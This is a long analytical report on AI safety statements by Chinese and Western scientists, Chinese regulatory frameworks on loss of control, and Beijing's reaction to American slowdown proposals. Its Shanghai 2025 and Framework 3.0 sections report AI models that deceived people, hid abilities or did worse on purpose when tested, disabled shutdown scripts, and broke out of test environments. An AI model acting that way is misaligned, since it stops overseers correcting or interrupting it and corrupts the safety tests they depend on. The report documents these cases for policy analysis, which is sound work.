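3. Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.
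4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out a cyberattack by itself that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. Without this rule the others would be hard to enforce, because a system that can hide its abilities can pass any test.

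The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is *able* to do. A developer who took them literally would have to hold back a model as soon as tests showed that it could do any of these things, even if it had never misbehaved. The rule on power seeking is much vaguer, since the signatories did not say how much influence is undue.

They did say how governments could enforce the lines. Each country would register large training runs and require developers to show, by thorough testing or even mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross a line. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found its rules good enough. This would give even reluctant governments a reason to regulate, but only if the countries with the largest markets were willing to turn away foreign AI and accept an audit themselves.

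Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, were among the signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that neither had expressed major concern about frontier risks before, and that their signatures did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measures. Zhang Hongjiang, a committed supporter, had by then twice signed a demand for a third of research budgets, but when speaking for himself at a discussion published later that month, he proposed at least 10% or 15%.

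### Venice, September 2024

The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, hosted the third meeting at its house in Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for humanity. People enjoy a public good, such as clean air, whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. The Oxford signatories had already called AI safety a global public good, and in July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper on the idea. Singer and colleagues name Xue Lan as the paper's lead drafter, so Chinese scholars helped develop the idea rather than simply signing on to a Western one.

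Nathan Gardels printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted states to prepare for an emergency without waiting to agree on when advanced AI would arrive. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and make sure each country had at least a register of models, rules on disclosure, and "tripwires", or agreed warning signs that call for action. Experts and safety authorities would also plan for incidents.

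The recommendations on safety assurance explain how a developer might prove that a model will not cross the Beijing red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design makes harm unlikely, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. States could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the safety case. The signatories wanted safety cases because tests give only a coarse picture of a model. They also wanted developers to monitor models after release and shut them down safely if someone used them in conditions the safety case did not cover.

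The third recommendation was research on verification, meaning ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets. Outside auditors, software records and devices built into AI chips might help. This is probably the most useful part of the statement for relations between China and the United States, since neither is likely to limit its own AI just because the other promises to do the same. The signatories wanted dedicated funds for this research, eventually growing to a third of spending on AI research and development.

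Although the Oxford and Beijing statements came earlier, Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, calls this the first consensus between leading Eastern and Western scientists on regulating AI. It was the most detailed statement up to then.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting took place from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before that year's WAIC, and focused on deception and misalignment. The signatories had previously described loss of control mostly as a future danger, but now wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI took this as a sign of greater urgency.

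Singer and colleagues cite new reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and others of models that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to share human values, or evaded oversight. If models behave well only when they detect a test, regulators who rely on tests will approve dangerous ones.

The signatories again asked for testing before release and monitoring afterwards. They also called for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The word "verifiable" was an improvement on the Beijing text, which had a rule against "undue" influence that nobody can check until someone defines "undue". Finally, they asked for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers need not add safety to a finished model.

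### London, April 2026

The fifth group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the English text and the official Chinese translation. The subject, attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, was much narrower than before.

The signatories predicted that non-state actors with very little capacity, including criminals and terrorists, would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expected that far more people would soon be able to attempt attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or air traffic control, which had once required large resources. They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had started too late, but that urgent action could still prevent harm to whole societies.

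They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at writing laboratory protocols and finding out why experiments fail. By mid-2025 they could also help non-experts with some steps of the laboratory work itself.

The remedies are more practical than those in earlier statements. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to a powerful model, so that the defenders could fix the flaws it found before attackers could use it. A legal agreement, "rather than voluntary commitments alone", would require developers to test a model and delay its release if its hacking ability reached certain levels. Laboratories that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' requests.

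Open weights were a delicate subject for the group. Bengio has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, who signed three of the earlier statements, publicly disagreed with him in February 2025. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. The London signatories wanted releases delayed where tests gave cause for concern, but did not ask for a ban. They also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, one of the few safeguards available for a model that anyone can modify.

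In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a translator's mistake, and a reason not to read too much into single words, including the "will" in the Chinese version of the Oxford statement.

### Why misuse came first in London

| Statement | Main danger | When | Red lines |
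|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Misuse, then loss of control | "In the coming decades" | Signatories ask for them |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | "Within our lifetimes" | Five |
| Venice, 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use | "At any time" | The Beijing list |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | First signs already visible | "Global" and "verifiable" |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks, then biological misuse | Within a year for cyberattacks | None |

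Misuse also came first in Oxford, so the order means less than the space given to each risk. The London signatories mentioned loss of control only in their last paragraph, where they said cyberattacks should serve as a warning about it and other later risks. They did not use the words "existential" or "red line".

Events explain much of this. On 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic announced Mythos, the model it held back because of its hacking ability. On 15 April two British ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The London signatories noted that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. In June, intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a similar warning, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is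 months", according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. But the organisers probably chose the subject before Mythos appeared, since an international meeting takes time to arrange.

The subject also suited both governments. Criminals and terrorists threaten both China and the United States, and each government can act against them without accusing the other. The signatories gave the two countries a particular responsibility for coordination and did not ask any state to give up its cyberweapons. They may have had the Trump administration in mind, which had shown little patience with warnings about safety. The two governments began official talks on AI within about a month, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 22 May, though nothing shows that the statement helped bring them about.

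Beijing was apparently willing to let the scientists talk about loss of control. MIRI notes that in July Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control". WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) covers threats to critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

There is little sign of a change of mind. Eleven days after the London meeting, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, who had both signed in Shanghai, spoke about existential risk at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives the meeting's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The London group most likely chose the danger that seemed closest, and it helped that both governments could discuss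 it.

### Chinese signatories with official or advisory posts

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the signatories of the first four statements. None of the Chinese names belongs to a serving minister or regulator, but several signatories are close to the government:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.
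- Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, signed the same three statements.
- Zeng Yi signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.
- Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy, helps set standards and tests models.
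- Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan have held leading posts at BAAI, which has government backing. All three signed in Beijing, and Zhang also signed in Oxford and Venice, and Wang in Venice.

Yao's standing is less formal. Xi once sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

### Influence in China

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials, who as hosts could express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

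In Shanghai the group again met senior officials and executives. Around the same time Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement there, joined Yao and two American technology executives in a meeting with Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

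The best evidence of influence is in the wording of later documents. The Venice signatories had asked for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. In February 2025 CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, asked for both in almost the same words in its launch document. It also wanted the world to be able to curb the "operation of dangerous models", a phrase from the Beijing statement. The wording is too close to be a coincidence. But Yao, Xue and Zeng are also leading figures in CnAISDA, so the overlap shows that they carried their ideas into a government-backed body, not that they persuaded anyone new.

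In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory took the idea further by publishing a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and several other dangers. Its researchers then tested 18 models against these thresholds. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, so the dialogues very probably influenced the framework. It may also have drawn on Western companies' safety policies, which already had similar thresholds.

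I can find no such clear trace in the highest-level policy.

 

Premier Li Qiang called AI an international public good in July 2025, but this only partly resembles the Venice statement, because he was speaking of AI itself rather than AI safety and linked the idea to help for the Global South. Xi's call in July 2026 for early warning and emergency response also resembles the Venice recommendations, but Chinese officials use the same terms about floods and epidemics, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a link.

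Outside China, more than 200 scientists and politicians demanded binding global red lines in September 2025. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) gives mass surveillance and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples of what they wanted to prohibit. Neither is on the Beijing list, so the idea of red lines has spread further than the five on it.

### Objections and the comparison with Pugwash

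Critics can fairly say that the signatories selected themselves, since they came to a meeting about extreme risks and agreed with its conclusions. Doubters such as Wu Hequan and Wang Weiguang are not on the lists of the first four meetings, so the "consensus" is not evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think. By refusing money from AI laboratories, the organisers answer a different suspicion, that companies are behind the warnings. Gardels goes further and calls the participants "disinterested scientists". That is true of many of them, but Zhang Peng runs an AI company and another signatory, Sam Bowman, works for Anthropic.

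A more serious objection is that the statements bind no company or government, and nobody has enforced a red line. The later statements strengthen this objection. The Shanghai signatories described behaviour close to the deception that the Beijing group wanted to forbid, and the London signatories described hacking abilities close to the red line on cyberattacks. Neither development led any government to adopt the five red lines as law. The organisers would probably agree that signatures are not enough, since the participants have asked for audits, an international body and a legal agreement.

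Their supporters' main reply is that meetings of scientists can take years to have an effect. Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which could not bind anyone either. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called for such meetings in 1955, and about thirty scientists from East and West first met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and Gardels credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban came in 1963, six years after the first conference, so it would be premature to call IDAIS a failure after three years.

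The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI models, and a scientist who convinces a minister has not yet convinced the companies. The test ban also followed the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened leaders more than any conference could. It still left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Verification is even harder for AI, as the Venice signatories recognised. The London signatories expected AI to cause its first serious damage within a year.

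## Loss of control in Chinese government documents and speeches

Chinese officials gradually took up the idea of losing control of AI. In 2017 they wanted AI to be "controllable", a vague term. In 2024 a standards committee described a future machine that might compete with people for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, printed a sentence about human survival.

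The texts differ greatly in authority. Companies must obey laws and regulations. Frameworks and guidelines show them what regulators want and sometimes become mandatory standards. A speech by Xi Jinping creates no legal duty for a company, but ministries have to respond to it, so it can matter more than a published standard.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Fu Ying's security centre at Tsinghua (Tsinghua CISS), reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of *shikong* for AI. The glossary applies the word both to machines that stop following their rules and to people who can no longer steer a machine. A delivery robot that drives into a crowd fits only the first sense if a guard can still switch it off. "Human control" also has a military use. According to Concordia AI's summary of the November 2025 arms control white paper, the government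 wanted people to keep control of weapon systems.

### "Controllable" AI, 2017 to 2023

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which was meant to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan aimed to ensure the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. It had high authority because State Council plans direct ministries and provinces, but control was a small part of a long document about research and industry. It also called on officials to watch AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

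In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding diplomatic proposal to other countries. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), from an industry ministry think tank, highlights his call to keep improving the technology's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. The Initiative also asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). In 2023 this phrase appeared beside requests for explainable and traceable systems, and an engineer could read it as ordinary good practice. It sounded more ominous when Xi used it again in 2026.

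Two weeks later, China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was much closer to what the worried scientists were saying. But the declaration is not a treaty, and Britain led the negotiations over its wording, so it is better evidence of what Beijing could accept than of what it would have written itself.

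### The first framework, September 2024

TC260, the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework included frontier risks. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out Xi's Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

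In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026), Reuters describes a Chinese AI safety framework that includes a loss-of-control scenario. According to the framework, nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Such a system might then compete with people for control. Reuters calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework.

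Self-replication and power seeking were also on the list of red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier. The drafters may have taken them from that list, though by 2024 both ideas were common in writing on AI risk. Self-awareness was not on the scientists' list, and its inclusion here suggests that the drafters still had something like a conscious machine in mind.

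### Speeches and plans in 2025

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, as Concordia AI reported. He also compared AI to a car, which nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison fits the official formula about development and *anquan* well, since the brakes are there to let the driver go faster. Ding is senior enough for the speech to count as the leadership's position, but he was addressing a foreign audience and mainly discussing rivalry between countries.

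The following month, the Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which listed AI as a possible source of emergencies, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. It may have the most practical authority of any text in this history, because officials at every level must draw up their own plans to match it. But the plan mentioned AI only briefly and did not explain what an AI emergency would look like.

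TC260 added some of this detail in September with guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. They would help a local official grade an incident, but they contain little about cases such as a model copying itself to servers abroad.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In July, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC. Its passage on safety proposes risk assessment, testing, shared information about threats and measures against misuse. Like the 2023 Initiative, the Action Plan is a proposal to other governments, and it covers international cooperation in more detail than loss of control over AI.

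### The second framework, September 2025

Reuters reports that the second edition of the framework describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2024 version, people might have had years to notice the danger growing. A sudden leap would leave much less time, so a regulator who waited for clear signs might act too late.

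TC260 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary that the regulator, the CAC, published on its website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". The commentary was not an official ruling.

The new edition also graded risks, while the first had graded only AI systems, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. An assessor considers how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it, then rates the risk on a five-step scale from "low" to "extremely serious". In principle, this allows light rules for a shopping assistant and heavy ones for a system that runs a power grid.

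At the CAC-organised World Internet Conference in November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts went further, warning of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and calling for international emergency procedures to suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of models. Zeng Yi led their report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

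### Why a state think tank ranked the risk medium to low

The same month, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety. Its researchers ranked risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they were and how mature the technology was.

The researchers gave self-aware AGI and loss of control a very high score for harm. But they thought both were unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature, so they ranked them as a medium-to-low priority. They ranked data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, as a medium priority, because these are much more likely and involve mature technology, even though they do less harm. They gave the highest priority to severe harm that existing systems already cause. They still wanted the government to carry out long-term monitoring of loss of control and prepare technically for it.

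A ministry with limited staff can reasonably deal first with harm that is already happening, but this method works badly for irreversible disasters. AGI is unlikely to escape control soon largely because the technology is immature, so the ranking marks the risk down for low likelihood and again for immaturity, which are nearly the same reason. Both scores could also stay low until shortly before the danger arrived.

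Only four months earlier, two CAICT researchers, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement, which described attempts by AI systems to evade control as already visible. Their signatures don't make the statement institute policy, but the contrast shows that researchers' warnings may not determine how their institute uses its resources. CAICT put much of its practical effort into coding models. In tests of 15 open-source models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

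### AI agents and Xi's speech, May to July 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies were selling agents that book, buy, write code and operate other software. In May the CAC issued joint guidelines for such agents. Under the guidelines, as reported by The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system flaws.

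The word "operational" probably makes this a narrower idea than the one in the frameworks. It would include an agent that deletes a company's customer records because it misunderstood an instruction, which is no threat to human survival. The remedies are still useful in both cases, since a developer who cannot interrupt an error-prone agent could not interrupt a more capable one either. The guidelines come from the regulator itself and therefore carry more weight than a TC260 framework, though less than a regulation.

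TC260 has also published a 90-page study of agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the study mostly covers near-term problems, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. The study also suggests limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Xi made four points in his speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026, on open development, safety, respect between civilisations and global governance. On safety, he asked for close attention to "inherent and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险) and said that AI should always remain under human control. He also explicitly mentioned loss of control (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, says that Xi had used the word in January about future technologies in general, but that this was his first known use of it for AI.

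The speech gave AI safety an unusually prominent place. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly with other topics. Xi had also discussed AI safety at some length a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference.

He also used the terms "inherent" and "derivative", which are categories from the TC260 frameworks. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained on state television, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (杭州网, 2026), that the first edition dealt with inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and with risks from its use. The second added derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. So in July 2026 China's leader was using terms that a technical committee had been developing for two years.

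Xi did not describe a scenario, and foreign analysts disagree about what he meant, so his remarks do not show that he fears a superintelligence. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), he said again during his September visit to Washington that people must keep AI under control, but he did not agree to slow its development.

### Framework 3.0, September 2026

TC260 released the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), says the committee worked under the CAC's guidance, with state institutes, researchers and companies. The framework opens with a sentence from Xi's July speech.

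The preface no longer treats the danger as wholly in the future. It says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of technical change will exceed what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning had used almost the same words at WAIC in July 2025. That may be a coincidence, but he had briefed the Politburo on AI, so his wording would have been a respectable source for the drafting committee to draw on.

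The most concrete passage concerns models that do not behave as expected. To finish a task, the drafters say, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, after changing or disabling the shutdown script.
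- Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of a closed test environment and into real outside systems in order to raise their scores.

The drafters name no companies, but the last example matches the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped from OpenAI. In August, before the document came out, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did something similar when it got round the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute.

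None of these examples requires a self-aware machine, which fits Fang Binxing's view of the danger and makes this account much better than the 2024 edition's. It is also more useful to testers, who can check whether a model disables a script but have no agreed test for self-awareness.

The framework says such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. Much of the framework still relies on testing.

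The principle of preventing loss of control was also revised. It now mentions agents that get out of control as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. That list closely follows Xi's. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about nine pages, nearly a fifth of the Chinese text. Wen says it was added because large models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so mistakes made in software could now do damage in the physical world.

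These passages alone give a misleading impression of the whole document. In the paragraph that introduces its principles, the document calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and a few lines later it calls for research into common rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). It also lists American-style export controls among the inherent risks of AI, using *anquan* in its broadest sense.

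### One sentence in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (求是, 2026), an article on the problems of governing AI worldwide, signed Qing Yuan. Near the end of a long paragraph on cross-border risks, the article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

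It is remarkable that the Central Committee's own journal printed this passage, which contains most of the argument that Yudkowsky and others make. The author introduces this danger as even more alarming than those just described, which include autonomous weapons and attacks on water and electricity systems. The Chinese phrase could also mean a "surge" of intelligence, so it may not refer exactly to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but the rest of the sentence leaves little doubt about what the author fears.

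It is also a single sentence. The next paragraph is entirely about the gap between rich and poor countries. Citing the World Bank, the author says that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Many developing countries lack computing power and data in their own languages, so they have little say when others write the rules. The author later accuses certain countries of using export controls and exclusive clubs to widen the gap, and returns to it again to propose computing power, training and simpler applications for the Global South.

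The article's remedies show the same priorities. It repeats the official line on monitoring, emergency response and human control, and calls for red lines that nobody may cross. But because governments trust each other so little, it proposes starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not list loss of control among them.

*Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the article on 27 November, with the sentence on survival still in it. The editors were therefore comfortable with the sentence, but they reprinted the whole first part, including the figures on inequality, so this doesn't show that they wanted to draw attention to it. The article has no legal force, but officials and scholars who read *Qiushi* now know that they may mention human extinction when discussing AI. That somewhat helps the scientists who have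 been doing so for years.

### What binds companies, and what regulators enforce

China's binding rules on AI deal mostly with matters other than loss of control. They cover the registration of chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and the design of AI companions. The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI but creates no new obligations for AI developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to make new binding law but kept its influence through the yearly frameworks.

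Enforcement has also focused on content. In June 2025 the CAC reported that, in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Asia Society found that content was still the regulators' main concern in 2026. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (第一财经, 2026), the legal commentator Zheng Youde wrote that China could teach America about the registration of models, testing, technical standards and content labels. He looked to the United States for alignment research and the testing of frontier models.

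The frameworks can still affect companies. Wen says regulators can measure companies against the third edition, even though it is not compulsory, and thinks companies that follow it will win their customers' trust. The frameworks could have a stronger effect if parts of them became national standards, as the 2024 safety requirements for chatbots did in 2025. TC260 could make a standard from the passages on deception and shutdown, but it would first have to turn them into tests that a company can pass or fail.

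A general AI law might give the government stronger powers. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. But Zhou says Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs a general law now. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation.

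The lack of such a law may matter less than it would in the United States. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and few people doubt that they could stop a training run. Knowing when to stop one would be harder. Three days after TC260 released the third framework, the state broadcaster's radio site quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026). Wang said China still urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Without such testing, regulators are unlikely to catch a model that hides its abilities from its testers.

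## Beijing's answer to American calls for a slowdown

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build AI in the United States began asking for a slower pace. Chinese officials had recently started to speak openly about loss of control, but they treated the most prominent proposal as an attack on China, even though their negotiators were discussing AI with Washington in the same month.

### The July letter and the September essay

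In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to a *New York Times* report that Cowhig quotes. Beijing does not seem to have replied officially. A Chinese ministry had little to reply to, since the letter was a request to Washington and employees cannot make promises on behalf of their companies.

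Chinese media reported some of the later American warnings without hostility. On 10 September the news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. In the passage that Cowhig translates, *Global Times* explains that the researchers did not think the threat was imminent, and does not mock them or question their motives.

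The tone changed when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September that called on developers to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. But Amodei also wanted Washington to slow China's progress by banning sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and by cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

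The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the tabloid's editorial said that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI and shut China out of governing the technology. The editorial did not deny the danger, but argued that excluding China would itself increase the "risks of loss of control".

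Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay. It also quoted the sentence most useful to his critics, which predicts that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models.

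Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain from calling their products dangerous. Once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. Liu may be right about the incentive, but a company can also profit from a true warning. He apparently accepts this, since he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

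The government joined in on 14 September. The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was more restrained. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, the newspaper's reporter Chen Qingrui (2026) quotes him complaining of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

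Beijing's advisers still opposed a slowdown in December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s account of a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, where Gao Wen declared that "Development is paramount". Gao, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, thought regulators should make systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back. In 2021 he had co-written one of China's first technical papers on the risks of AGI, so he was already familiar with the danger.

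### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin published an essay in the journal of the CAC, China's internet regulator. Chen is the minister of state security and runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. Given the timing, he is very unlikely to have written it as a reply, but foreign journalists read the two essays together.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes six major risks that Chen Yixin listed. The first is that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The minister wrote that hostile forces can now invent political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The others are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms to make decisions in governing society, and AI's effects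 on war.

The passage on cyberattacks names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Such models can quickly find many flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out the whole operation, so attackers need less skill and money. The minister saw this as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

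The worry is reasonable, since the Five Eyes intelligence agencies had issued a similar warning in June and Anthropic itself had held Mythos back. The essay is one-sided, though. Chen Yixin, the minister, worried about who builds the most capable models but, as Martin points out, did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

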